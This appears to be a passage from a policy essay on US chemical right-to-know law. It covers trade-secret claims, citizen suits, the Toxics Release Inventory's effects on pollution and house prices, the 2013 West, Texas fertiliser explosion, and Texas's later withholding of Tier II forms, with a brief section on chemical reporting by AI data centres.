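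To keep a chemical's name secret, a company must show four things. It must have kept the name confidential, except from government officials, its own employees and people bound by confidentiality agreements. No other law may require it to make the name public. Disclosure must be likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position. Competitors must not be able to identify the chemical readily by reverse engineering, for example by analysing the product. The company answers specific questions on each point, including how it uses the chemical and why a rival would value knowing this, and an owner or senior manager signs a certification. If the company ever files the name without claiming it as a trade secret, the name is no longer secret.

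Some people can still obtain the name of a chemical withheld as a trade secret. In a medical emergency, the company must give it immediately to a doctor or nurse treating someone exposed to the chemical, and can ask for a confidentiality agreement only afterwards. Outside an emergency, a health professional who needs the name for diagnosis or treatment must first request it in writing and sign an agreement, as must local government health staff studying exposure in the community. A professional can sue if the company refuses. Congressional committees can see everything, and a governor can request the information that EPA holds. The trade-secret section does not cover release notices, so a company must name a secret chemical once a reportable amount escapes.

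These exceptions would have given the doctors at Bhopal an immediate right to learn that the stored chemical was methyl isocyanate, but knowing this would not have settled the later dispute over hydrogen cyanide.

Residents also have rights when a company claims secrecy. If a company withholds a chemical's name from its inventory, the state must identify the chemical's health effects and disclose them to anyone who asks. Anyone may petition EPA to release the name, and petitioners need not live near the plant or show an injury. The agency has 30 days to decide whether the company's reasons, if true, would justify secrecy. If they would, the company has another 30 days to supply detailed evidence, and EPA decides whether the reasons are true. If they would not, the company has 30 days to appeal or, for good cause, to add to its reasons. Whichever side loses can go to court, and a petitioner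 who has waited nine months without a decision can sue the agency. A company that makes a frivolous secrecy claim faces a $25,000 penalty.

A company may withhold a chemical's name as soon as it files a trade secret claim in the proper form. EPA may review the company's reasons on its own initiative but has to do so only when someone petitions, so an unchallenged claim can stand for years. Wolf describes withholding as subject to EPA's approval, which overstates the check. Petitioners must also argue about a chemical they cannot name, using a copy of the company's reasons that may have confidential passages removed.

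Even so, the section rightly requires the company to justify each secret in writing to an agency that knows what the secret is, and the public still learns the hazard. Under the rule for storage locations, an owner can conceal the position of a tank simply by asking, which shows how much less protection residents would have had without the trade-secret procedure.

### Penalties and citizen suits

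As passed, the act allowed EPA to seek up to $25,000 for each missing inventory, and each further day counted as a separate violation. A company that failed to report a release faced the same daily maximum, or $75,000 if it was a repeat offender. Anyone who knowingly and willfully failed to give notice of a release could go to prison for up to two years. EPA has since raised the dollar amounts for inflation.

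Congress also left the states free to do more. The act expressly preempts no state or local law, though it requires later laws to use the federal format for data sheets. This protected statutes like New Jersey's.

The act lets any person sue a company for failing to submit an inventory, a data sheet, a toxic release form or the written notice that follows a leak. The court can order the company to comply and can impose the act's civil penalties. Citizens cannot sue over a company's failure to make the immediate telephone call reporting a leak. Before suing, they must give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and EPA. They cannot sue if EPA is already pursuing the company diligently.

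In 1995 an environmental group, Citizens for a Better Environment, notified a Chicago steel company that it had not filed its inventory and toxic release forms since 1988, the first year they were due. The company filed all the overdue forms during the 60-day notice period, and EPA chose not to act. The group then sued for penalties, access to the company's records and its legal costs.

In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Plaintiffs in federal court must have suffered an injury that the court can remedy, and Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that nothing the group requested would remedy any injury it had suffered. Civil penalties would go to the Treasury, and an order allowing inspections would guard against future violations, which the group had not alleged were likely. A request for the cost of bringing the suit could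 not itself justify the suit. The Court did not decide whether being denied information that the act requires is itself an injury. All nine justices agreed that the suit failed, but Justice Stevens would have decided it on the statute, because he read the act as not allowing suits over entirely past violations.

After this decision, a company that had ignored the act for years could escape a citizen suit by filing all its overdue reports once it received the warning letter. EPA could still punish the past violations, and citizens could still sue a company that kept refusing to file. In a 2000 water pollution case, the Court confirmed that citizens may seek penalties for violations that are continuing when they sue. But a company that doesn't expect EPA to penalize it now has less reason to file on time.

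The ruling weakened deterrence more than it reduced the supply of information. Within two months, the group's letter led the company to file the forms that the law had not made it file in seven years, and the group's members could then read them. The delay still matters for consent, because residents who learned in 1995 what the plant had held in 1988 could not use that knowledge in any decision they made in between, such as whether to buy a house nearby or support the company's application for a permit.

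### How well the local committees work

The committees have the widest duties under the act but the least support. Wolf points out that Congress authorised no federal money for the planning itself. It did authorise $5 million a year, an average of $100,000 per state, for training grants from 1987 to 1990, and required other sources to pay at least a fifth of the cost of each programme.

Local committees are hard to compel to do their work, so one that stops meeting breaks the law without much risk. According to Wolf, the act gives EPA no means of enforcement against a governor, a commission or a committee that neglects its duties. Citizens can sue a governor or a state commission that fails to make information available or leaves a Tier II request unanswered for 120 days, but the act does not list local committees among the possible defendants.

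Researchers at George Washington University surveyed the committees nationwide in 1994 and rated about a fifth inactive. Many others had met only some of the act's requirements. These shares may have changed since then. Compliance is also weak evidence of preparedness, because a committee can meet and file its plan without the firefighters ever rehearsing it. Officials had received a report of the chemical that exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, but this did not keep the firefighters safe.

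Where a committee is active, the act can work much as its supporters hoped. The fire chief knows what is in the building, hospital staff know what they may have to treat, and a reporter or neighbour on the committee can explain the forms to people who would never request them. Where a committee is inactive, the company still sends its forms each March and the resident can request them by letter, but nobody has turned them into a plan, and she may have trouble finding anyone to reply.

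### The chemicals in a data centre

The act applies to data centres used to train and run AI models as it does to any other workplace that holds hazardous chemicals. Many data centres use lead-acid batteries to power the computers during an outage until diesel generators start. The batteries contain sulfuric acid, which is on EPA's list. Its planning quantity is 1,000 pounds, but operators must report it in their inventories from 500 pounds. The act's exemption for solids sealed inside manufactured goods does not cover battery acid, which is a liquid.

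Under EPA's planning rules, a company counts only the weight of the acid in a mixture and adds up all the acid on the site. A battery holding 50 pounds of fluid that is 35 per cent acid counts for 17.5 pounds. A large data centre may have thousands of such batteries, and 29 are enough to pass the inventory threshold. With 58, the site passes the planning threshold, at which the operator must also identify itself to the state and the local committee and name an emergency coordinator.

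Diesel is not on the list of extremely hazardous substances, so the ordinary threshold of 10,000 pounds applies. That is about 1,400 gallons, which a single large generator's tank can exceed. For filling stations that sell fuel mainly to the public, the threshold is 100,000 gallons in compliant underground tanks. A data centre's neighbours can therefore request its Tier II form to see how much acid and diesel it holds, under the same 45-day rule as the neighbours of the water plant.

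A bill now before Congress would add a second report. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, H.R. 9183, which Representative Don Beyer introduced with Barragán on 8 June. Operators of sites above 50 megawatts that house equipment for training or running AI would have to file public annual reports with EPA on the "full range of environmental impacts". Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. A 2024 bill on the same subject would have made reporting voluntary.

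The bill is weaker than the 1986 act in two respects. Its exception for confidential commercial information is much broader than an exception for the name of a chemical, and could cover many of the figures that residents would want. Its penalties are also slower, because EPA would first ask an operator that had failed to report to correct the failure, and could impose a penalty only once the report was six months late. The bill does not set the amount of the penalty or authorise extra money for the agency. Like the 1986 act, it would leave state laws in place.

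Neither the act nor the bill requires an operator to report which models it trains in the building, what they can do or how they have failed. The 1986 act would apply in the same way to a building that housed a bank's payment records. The bill mentions AI training and use only to determine which sites must report.

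## The Toxics Release Inventory: did publication reduce pollution or inform residents?

Tier II forms list the chemicals a plant stores. Under Section 313 of the 1986 act, plants also report what leaves the site in an ordinary year through the chimney, down the drain or on a lorry to a landfill, and these figures make up the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Most of the releases are intentional and lawful, and a tank of methyl isocyanate that never leaked would add nothing to the totals, so the inventory is a poor guide to the risk of another Bhopal.

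Congress added section 313 to the bill at the last minute, and few people noticed. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that neither EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing figures seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties. A decade later, Wolf judged section 313 the most far-reaching of the act's right-to-know provisions.

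### Who reports, and how they arrive at a figure

Section 313 at first applied only to manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees. A plant had to report a listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, such as cleaning metal parts with a solvent. Both thresholds depend on how much of the chemical the plant handles, not how much escapes. A factory that processes 30,000 pounds in sealed equipment and loses 50 has to report, while a workshop that uses 9,000 pounds of solvent and lets it all evaporate does not.

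The original list had about 320 chemicals, which the drafters took from lists New Jersey and Maryland had compiled for their own use. EPA nearly doubled it in 1994. From the 1998 reporting year it added power stations, metal mines and several other industries, and it later cut the reporting threshold to 10 pounds for mercury and 100 pounds for lead. For 2007, about 22,000 facilities reported on nearly 650 chemicals and chemical categories, according to EPA's *2007 Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Public Data Release Report* (2009).

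For each chemical, the plant files a yearly form giving the pounds it released to air, water and land and the pounds it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. Since 1991 the form has also covered recycling. The plant does not have to report how much of the chemical it used. Industry groups repeatedly defeated proposals to require that figure, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and create more paperwork.

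Companies may estimate these amounts rather than measure them. A plant that buys 10,000 pounds of solvent and ships 4,000 pounds away as waste might report that the other 6,000 evaporated. Companies can choose among several estimating methods, and switching methods can change the reported figures even if actual releases stay the same. Graham and Miller report that when the paper industry adopted a new method for 1994, some mills' reported air releases of methanol rose tenfold. The totals also count every pound alike, although some chemicals are far more toxic than others and a release in a city reaches more people than one in open country.

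### The first publication

Plants filed their first forms in July 1988, covering 1987, and EPA published the results the following June. Wolf counts 74,152 chemical reports from 19,278 plants. The plants reported a total of more than 20 billion pounds, which EPA called startling. They reported 2.7 billion pounds of toxic releases to the air. In 1985 Henry Waxman, the congressman who had published Union Carbide's safety survey, had estimated these air releases at 80 million pounds a year, and industry had dismissed his figure as environmental paranoia.

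These totals were incomplete. EPA believed that nearly 30,000 companies should have reported, and about a third had not. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 1990 that most of these non-reporters were small or medium-sized and did not know about the requirement. It also criticised EPA for doing little to find them.

Just before the figures were published, Monsanto, one of the largest air polluters, promised to cut its releases by 90 per cent from their 1987 level by 1992. Its vice-chairman said the company had known that the numbers were high and that "the public wasn't going to like it". Monsanto later announced that it had met the target, but environmental groups replied that some of the decline came from recalculating the figures. The chemical manufacturers' association had launched the Responsible Care programme in 1988, promising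 to go beyond legal requirements and open plants to visitors. The association's head admitted that the industry "had no choice". EPA then set voluntary targets for companies to cut releases of seventeen priority chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995.

Publication also changed the law. EPA had regulated only seven toxic air pollutants in nineteen years, and only one was among the 25 chemicals that made up most of the reported air releases. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required the agency to regulate more than 170 chemicals from the inventory's list. This change in the law was probably the inventory's largest effect, but it makes the others harder to measure, because a company that cut its air releases after 1990 may have been preparing for the new limits.

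### Investors and newspapers

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that when the inventory data were released in June 1989, shares in the companies that had reported earned less that day than their usual relation to the market would predict. The shortfall was larger than chance would explain, and the average company lost $4.1 million in market value. Publication should not have moved share prices if investors had already known how much each company polluted. Hamilton also found that newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

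A loss of that size is minor for a large company, and a one-day fall does not show that anyone polluted less afterwards. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry. Because the comparison is within industries, an industry-wide trend cannot explain the result. But it could still reflect regression to the mean, because a company that shocked investors had probably reported an unusually high figure, and an unusually high estimate tends to be followed by a lower one even if nobody complains.

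Later work suggests this pressure is uneven. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that investors reacted differently in each. Campa's *Press and Leaks* (2012) matched 25,523 plants with nearby newspapers from 1998 to 2009. Plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions. In her model, companies adjust their emissions in advance because a story might drive customers away. If she is right, the pressure would weaken where local papers close.

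Yearly lists of top polluters were also compiled from the data, and Graham and Miller write that executives' overriding goal was to be off the list by the next edition. That favoured quick measures such as better maintenance, or replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one that might be no safer. Between 1995 and 1997, plants that reported more than 100,000 pounds, which were the most likely to appear on such lists, cut their releases and transfers by 7 per cent, while plants that reported less increased theirs by 4 per cent.

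In a survey from the early 1990s, managers most often said they had cut releases to comply with regulations and protect their employees' health. Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan discuss the survey in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a volume of conference papers, and argue that disclosure might achieve much less without the regulations behind it. Managers may prefer to cite a worthy reason rather than bad publicity, but the survey is still some evidence against crediting publicity with all the reductions.

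Their own research covered 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997. In the average state, 134 plants reduced their releases and 100 increased them. States with more conservation group members had a higher ratio of plants cutting releases to plants increasing them. Organised residents may have caused this, or such states may have had stricter regulators or cleaner industries.

### How much of the decline was real

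Reported releases fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999, to 1.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller calculate this for the original manufacturing industries and leave out chemicals that EPA added or removed during that period, which is one reason their totals are so much smaller than the figure announced in 1989. Reported releases dropped by 37 per cent in the first five years and by only 10 per cent in the next five. EPA officials attributed the slowdown to rapid economic growth and to companies having used up their cheap options.

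Some of the decline had nothing to do with publicity. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 per cent of the reduction in discharges to rivers and other surface water. One had closed, one was running below capacity because of weak demand, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with EPA. Some of the decline was also only on paper. For example, a plant could stop reporting recycling by reclassifying it as part of its production process. One analysis of changes in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 found that half of the reductions were only on paper.

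The thresholds can produce a similar illusion. Suppose two plants in a town clean metal parts with the same solvent, which has a reporting threshold of 10,000 pounds. In the second year, the first plant cuts its use slightly and the other changes nothing.

| | Pounds used | Pounds released | Pounds reported as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, year 1 | 10,400 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Plant A, year 2 | 9,900 | 5,700 | No report |
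| Plant B, year 1 | 40,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Plant B, year 2 | 40,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Town, year 1 | 50,400 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Town, year 2 | 49,900 | 19,700 | 14,000 |

Solvent releases into the town's air fell by 1.5 per cent, but the inventory shows a fall of 30 per cent. The thresholds can also distort rankings. In the second year, a third plant that used 12,000 pounds and released 1,000 would appear to pollute more than Plant A, which released almost six times as much.

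Nobody can normally tell how often this happens, because a plant that stops reporting does not have to explain why. But Massachusetts requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use, and its form has an optional question about why they stopped reporting one. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) used these records to estimate the effect. In a draft published under the name Lori Snyder in the EPA volume, Bennear found 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants answered the question in about a third of these cases. Two-thirds of those that answered said they still used the chemical but had fallen below the threshold, and only 7 per cent said they had switched to a different one.

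Bennear concluded that the reporting thresholds could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts, and could put plants in the wrong quarter of a ranking up to 45 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every plant that fell below the threshold kept releasing as much each year as it had last reported. Even on that assumption, the thresholds would not explain most of the state's decline.

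In a presentation, Bennear (2008) described a more direct test of whether publicity reduces pollution. She compared chemicals that a plant had just begun to report with chemicals that the same plant already reported. If publication causes reductions, pollution from the newly reported chemicals should fall faster. She found only limited evidence that the trends differed, with a small improvement in a couple of industries. This weakens the case that publication reduced pollution, although plants used to public scrutiny might have started cutting an unlisted chemical before they had to report it.

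Companies might also misreport what they release. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the air. They also tested whether the reported figures followed Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of numbers in many large sets of real measurements begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, and the researchers inferred that plants were not estimating these two emissions accurately.

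Neither test shows that anyone lied. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses, and managers who rounded their figures or copied last year's could disturb the pattern of digits without meaning to deceive. A later paper, *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014), found that lead reports became more reliable over time, and a more recent study that applied Benford's law to the inventory found no sign of widespread error or manipulation. The monitors gave researchers measurements to compare with the reports. Any law that relies on self-reports needs such a comparison, including the new state laws for AI developers.

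Part of the decline was therefore real, since mills closed and companies changed their solvents and maintenance, but how much is uncertain. How much of it was due to publicity is even harder to estimate, because no national record of toxic releases existed before the inventory to show the earlier trend.

### The rule of 2006

The government can also change the reported total by moving the thresholds. In 1994 EPA allowed plants that produced no more than 500 pounds of waste containing a chemical to file a short certificate with no quantities on it. In December 2006 it raised that limit to 5,000 pounds, if the plant released no more than 2,000 of them. EPA said the change would reduce the burden on companies. U.S. PIRG's *Toxic Pollution and Health in US Communities* (2007) objected that it gave some polluters a free pass, and GAO warned that it could reduce the information available to many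 communities. Twelve state attorneys general sued in November 2007.

When EPA published the 2006 data, it reported that emissions had fallen in most places. Environmentalists questioned the finding because the rule had limited what plants reported. Logomasini (2010), in *Toxics Release Inventory*, recounts the dispute for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, and treats much of the opposition as political hype.

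The two sides were partly measuring different things. When EPA first proposed the short certificate in 1994, it calculated that the exemption would remove about 0.01 per cent of the releases reported nationally, but conceded that some communities would lose almost all their data on waste. An investor comparing large companies would hardly notice the loss, but a family living beside an exempted plant might have no data left to look up.

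Congress overturned the 2006 rule in a spending act in March 2009, and EPA restored the 500-pound limit. In a 2019 defence act, Congress added a group of PFAS, industrial chemicals that break down extremely slowly, to the inventory with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds. As of 2026, the statute still requires plants to file every July.

### What residents learned

EPA has described the inventory's goal as empowering citizens to hold companies and local governments accountable. For *TRI to Communicate*, Atlas (2007) surveyed 1,292 people in two counties over three phases about their knowledge of it. Only very small percentages mentioned the inventory without prompting or recognised its name. When he asked respondents to name local facilities that used hazardous chemicals, even fewer named one that reported to the inventory. Two counties cannot represent the whole country, but awareness was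 so low that people elsewhere would have to be very different to change the general picture.

People might still use the information without remembering where it came from, for instance after reading in a newspaper that a factory was a heavy polluter. House prices give some evidence on this, since buyers who learn about pollution should pay less to live beside it. An early study found that even large declines in reported releases raised nearby house prices by no more than half a per cent, and the economists who ran it doubted whether the public could make sense of complex emissions data.

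Nicholas Sanders, an economist then at the College of William and Mary, reached a different conclusion by studying plants new to the inventory. Power stations, mines and other heavy polluters had joined in 1998, and the public first saw their figures in 2000. He found that the new data changed households' beliefs about how polluted their area was. In a later study of individual house sales, Moulton, Sanders and Wentland found that news coverage of the data lowered prices, but only within half a mile of plants that reported more than 100 tons.

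These results can be reconciled. The early study tested whether buyers respond to gradual changes in the figures, and apparently they do not. The later ones tested whether buyers respond when a newspaper reports that a nearby power station is among the worst polluters, and those buying closest to it do. The information benefits people who have yet to buy. A family that already owns a house near the plant learns about the pollution, but its house loses value, which makes it harder to move away.

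Residents who gained the most from the inventory usually had an organisation to read it for them. Wolf describes a citizens' group in Akron, Ohio, that used the data to get BF Goodrich to commit to cutting its toxic air emissions by 70 per cent. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense opened a website, Scorecard, where people could enter a postal code, see the polluters in their county and send a ready-made fax to a company's president. The head of the chemical manufacturers' association promptly told its members that they would have to make further cuts.

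The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Toxic Chemicals Are Released In Your Neighborhood?* describes a "good neighbor" agreement with the drug company Syntex, which promised to set up an advisory panel to monitor its progress. Researchers at the University of Colorado later judged the agreement generally effective in substantially reducing air emissions. These agreements come closer to public consent than any of the inventory's other effects, because residents negotiate the terms and can check whether the company keeps to them. But they require someone with the time and skill to negotiate, and most neighbourhoods beside a reporting plant have never had such an agreement.

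### Why companies responded more than neighbours

Mary Graham later offered an explanation with Archon Fung and David Weil in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that publishing information achieves nothing by itself. Users have to notice it, understand it and change what they do, and the organisation that disclosed it has to notice their response and change in turn. This is likely only if the information becomes part of decisions that both sides already make routinely. Los Angeles County, for example, requires restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window. Customers see the grade when choosing where to eat, and the owner soon sees the effect on trade.

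The inventory fits the routines of investors and analysts, who already compare companies, and of reporters, who can write about the state's worst polluters every year. Companies notice the reaction because they already watch their share prices and press coverage. Residents have no comparable routine. They seldom choose where to live, the data are more than a year old by the time they can read them, and they cannot tell from the pounds of a chemical reported whether their children are in danger. If they are alarmed, they have no regular occasion to tell the company, so it may never learn that they read its report.

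Their account explains the pattern better than indifference among residents does, because buyers near the largest polluters did respond when a newspaper brought them the figures. It also suggests that a better website would help only a little. Scorecard gave residents a way to reply to companies, but they still had to think of visiting it.

Cohen, one of the two economists who linked share prices to emissions, separates two purposes of disclosure in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001). It can reduce pollution and satisfy the belief that people have a right to know when someone else's pollution may affect them. The inventory made more progress with the first. A company that cuts its releases because its shares have fallen makes its neighbours safer, but they have not agreed to the pollution that remains, and most of them do not know how much there is.

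## West, Texas, 2013: a hazard that was reported and not acted on

The Tier II form, a yearly list of the hazardous chemicals a site holds, should be at least as useful to firefighters and local emergency planning committees as the Toxics Release Inventory was to investors. In February 2013 an official at a fertiliser depot in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people, certified a form that listed 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. On 17 April the depot caught fire and the ammonium nitrate exploded.

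### The depot and the explosion

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser. It does not burn by itself, but it makes other things burn faster, and it can explode if it is heated, confined or contaminated. The West Fertilizer Company, which sold and blended fertiliser for local farmers, kept it in plywood bins in a wooden building built in 1961. The building had no sprinklers or fire detection system, according to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

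The Texas State Fire Marshal's Office puts the first report of the fire at about 7.29 pm and the explosion at about 7.51. The building held between 40 and 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, of which about 30 detonated. The board thinks the burning building heated the pile while soot and molten asphalt from the roof mixed into the pile's surface. When the board published its findings in January 2016, investigators had not determined what started the fire and had not ruled out arson.

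Fifteen people died, twelve of them emergency responders. Two of the other three were in an apartment complex about 450 feet away. Hospitals treated more than 260 people, and the blast damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site. The town lost a 145-bed nursing home about 500 feet from the depot and a school about 550 feet from it. The school was empty because the fire broke out in the evening. Insurance-related losses came to around $230 million. The company had $1 million of cover and filed for bankruptcy.

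The responders had prepared for a chemical release rather than an explosion. Cappiello, Gillum and Plushnick-Masti (2013), in *Terror fears keep toxic plants hidden from public*, report that firefighters were hosing down tanks of liquid ammonia, another fertiliser, because they feared the tanks would rupture. George Smith, who directed the town's emergency medical service, had run to the nursing home to prepare for a chemical spill. "We never thought of an explosive potential," he said.

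### Where the form went

The company sent a Tier II form each year to the state health department, the McLennan County emergency planning committee and the West Volunteer Fire Department. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board obtained the forms for 2000 to 2012 and found that all of them listed the ammonia, but only the last listed ammonium nitrate. A week after the explosion, Click2Houston (2013), the website of a Houston television station, had found the same pattern in seven years of forms. So officials had about two months' notice of the ammonium nitrate, which farmers had been buying at the depot for much longer.

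An exemption in the 1986 act helps explain the gap. Companies need not list fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer. The county committee believed that this covered both the depot's ammonia and its ammonium nitrate, and the state agreed. They were wrong about the ammonia, because the exemption does not apply to the act's planning rules. Ammonia's planning quantity is 500 pounds, and the depot held 34,000. They were at least partly wrong about the ammonium nitrate too, because EPA had told the industry's trade association in 2010 that fertiliser a company means to blend does not qualify. An annex to the county's emergency plan should name every site holding an extremely hazardous substance above its planning quantity, or more than 10,000 pounds of any other hazardous chemical. The depot should have been listed for both chemicals, but it was not listed at all.

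Accounts differ on how often the committee met. The board cites the committee's bylaws in saying that the committee meets four times a year. It adds that the company did not appear on the attendance roster in more than 21 years. The Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had not held a full meeting since 2011, citing Frank Patterson, the county's emergency operations coordinator. Patterson also said that he had not read the company's report. His admission is better evidence of what happened than the bylaws are.

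The fire department had made no plan for a fire at the depot and had never held a drill there, and no rule required it to. Firefighters could have learned the chemical's name, quantity and location from the form, but they would have needed the manufacturers' safety data sheets to understand the danger. Even those sheets did not make clear when to withdraw. One supplier's sheet warned that the chemical might detonate if heated under confinement and advised crews to withdraw from a "massive" fire, but did not define "massive". The other supplier's sheet instructed firefighters to flood the fire with water and did not mention distance.

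Nobody was required to send the neighbours any information. On 12 February, the month it certified its form, the company burned pallets and brush without telling the school next door. The principal called the emergency services, and staff took the pupils to another school for half an hour. The school district thought smoke was the main problem, so it reasonably asked for notice of future burns.

The board found that residents knew about the risk of ammonia leaks and were not very worried by it. That might count as a loose kind of acceptance, but it did not extend to an explosion. Many residents must have known that the depot sold ammonium nitrate, since their neighbours bought it there, but few seem to have known that it could explode. Some of the company's employees told the board that they had not known this, and many of the others knew only because of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995.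 A resident who requested the Tier II form would have learned that the depot stored ammonium nitrate, which was already easy to find out. To consent to living nearby, she would also have needed to know that an explosion there could destroy her house.

### Why the accident plan left out the explosive

The depot had also filed a plan with EPA under the Risk Management Program, which requires high-hazard sites to assess what an accident could do. According to the Insurance Journal (2013), the 2011 filing described a ten-minute release of ammonia gas but no explosion. The company did not have to describe one because the program covers only the toxic and flammable substances on EPA's list, which includes ammonia but not ammonium nitrate.

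In the early 1990s, EPA considered adding reactive chemicals such as ammonium nitrate to its rules, but decided it had no adequate technical basis for estimating what they could do beyond a site's boundary. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended in 2002 that EPA cover reactive hazards, and by 2016 the agency had not started to write a rule. Other agencies also collected information about chemicals, but the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers* explains that each one collects what its own mission requires, so some understand a site's chemicals much less fully than others.

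The board concluded that employees and responders knew more about the ammonia because the programme covered it. This is some evidence that making a company study a hazard teaches people about it, although the firefighters had also learned about ammonia from earlier leaks. It also suggests a drawback of partial disclosure, because the official account of what could go wrong at the depot was about the tanks, and the firefighters pointed their hoses at them.

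### How the town reached the depot

The depot opened in 1962 among fields, with one house about 250 feet from its boundary. West adopted its first zoning rules in 1967. The nursing home and a group of houses were built about 500 feet away in 1972, and over the years the town added a park, apartments and schools on the same side. The company kept its fertiliser on a part of the site outside the city limits, where the city had no authority. Inside the limits, the city zoned everything as residential and let older businesses stay. Texas set no minimum distance between such a depot and a school, and state law limits a city's power to remove a hazard that predates its zoning.

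These were public decisions, some made by elected officials, and so the closest West came to public consent. But the people who made them could not have learned about the explosive from a right-to-know form, because the nursing home was built before the 1986 act and all the buildings were standing by the time the company first listed ammonium nitrate.

### Rules or information

On another reading of the disaster, the main problem was weak safety regulation rather than poor disclosure. Even if neighbours had known the dangers of ammonium nitrate, they could not have replaced the plywood bins or installed sprinklers. Texas had no statewide fire code, so most fire departments had no power to inspect a depot or order changes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore asked federal regulators to require fireproof bins, sprinklers and minimum distances from other hazards and from the site's boundary.

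In Western Australia, a depot that stores more than ten tonnes of ammonium nitrate must be at least 240 metres (790 feet) from housing, and the government can make one that is too close reduce its stock. The apartments, the nursing home and the nearer school in West were all well inside that distance. A siting rule like this would have protected their occupants whether or not they had heard of the chemical.

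Texans' behaviour after 2013 also supports this reading. The whole state had seen what ammonium nitrate could do, but the Texas Tribune (2016) reported that 83 per cent of the 40 Texas sites storing it were still within a quarter of a mile of a home, and nearly half were within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home. Before the explosion, the depot's insurer did act on what it had learned. It declined to renew the company's property policy in 2010 because the company had repeatedly ignored safety recommendations, such as replacing corroded wiring. The insurer could easily refuse at each annual renewal, but its refusal protected only itself, since the company found another insurer.

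This reading does not account well for the firefighters, who were most of the dead. In July 2009 a welder accidentally heated a bin of ammonium nitrate at a fertiliser plant in Bryan, about 100 miles south of West. The firefighters learned what was smouldering, decided not to fight the fire, and evacuated more than 80,000 people. The building burned to the ground without exploding, and nobody was seriously hurt. Bryan had the same weak state rules as West, but its firefighters had better information and knew what to do with it. Local agencies wrote up the lessons, but the board found no record that the West fire department received a copy.

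So better storage rules might have prevented the explosion, and better information would probably have saved most of the responders even if the depot had still exploded. The rules would have done more good, but they would not have settled whether the town agreed to whatever danger remained. Texans would soon find it harder to consider that question.

### Texas withholds the forms

On 22 May 2014 the office of the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state health department could withhold its Tier II forms from the public. A week later a building containing ammonium nitrate caught fire in central Athens, Texas. The fire chief saw the size of the blaze, ordered his crews back and let it burn while police cleared the surrounding streets. Nobody was hurt. Shipp (2014), a reporter for the Dallas television station WFAA, then asked the health department for the building's latest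 form. The department refused, citing the ruling, although its website still described the forms as public.

The ruling relied on a 2003 homeland security law, according to *Point Austin*, a critical newspaper column by King (2014). Abbott argued that official confidentiality could stop terrorists, according to the Associated Press's report *Abbott*. The concern was plausible, because the Oklahoma City bomber had mixed the same kind of fertiliser with fuel, and a list of every site in Texas, with quantities, would make it easier for a thief to find. But the Center for Public Integrity's *Right to Know* reports that another Texas agency, the State Chemist, was publishing the full addresses of businesses licensed to sell fertiliser.

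Abbott, who was running for governor, said that residents had lost nothing, since any Texan could ask any company what chemicals it held and was entitled to an answer within ten days. "You know where they are if you drive around," he told reporters, according to the Texas Tribune. His spokesman told the Dallas Observer that it was "simply false" to say the public had lost access (*You Can Find Out If You Live Near Explosive Chemicals*). The Center for Effective Government objected that Abbott had shifted the work of investigating onto residents (*Yet Another Chemical Plant Fire in Texas Underscores the Importance of Disclosure*).

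Abbott's two arguments also weaken each other. If anyone can get the information by asking, so can a terrorist, although he would have to approach one company at a time and might leave a trace. Asking also helps only if the company gives a full answer. A resident of West who had asked to see the depot's Tier II form in any year from 2001 to 2012 would have found ammonia listed but not ammonium nitrate.

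The state's environmental commission now keeps the forms. Under the Texas Public Information Act, an agency that wants to withhold a record has ten business days to ask the attorney general for a ruling, and officials have continued to ask. The health department asked to withhold all the forms for 2013 and 2014 (Texas Attorney General, 2015). Fort Bend County asked to withhold every form for its local committee's area, according to another letter from the attorney general. That request matters more for residents, who can normally get a form from the local committee. The commission asked to withhold forms in 2017 (Texas Attorney General, 2017) and again in 2019.

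Those four disputes were about requests for forms in bulk, which the federal act gives no one a right to receive. Shipp had named the Athens building in his request, and the health department still refused it.

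## Chemical worst-case scenarios: published, then restricted

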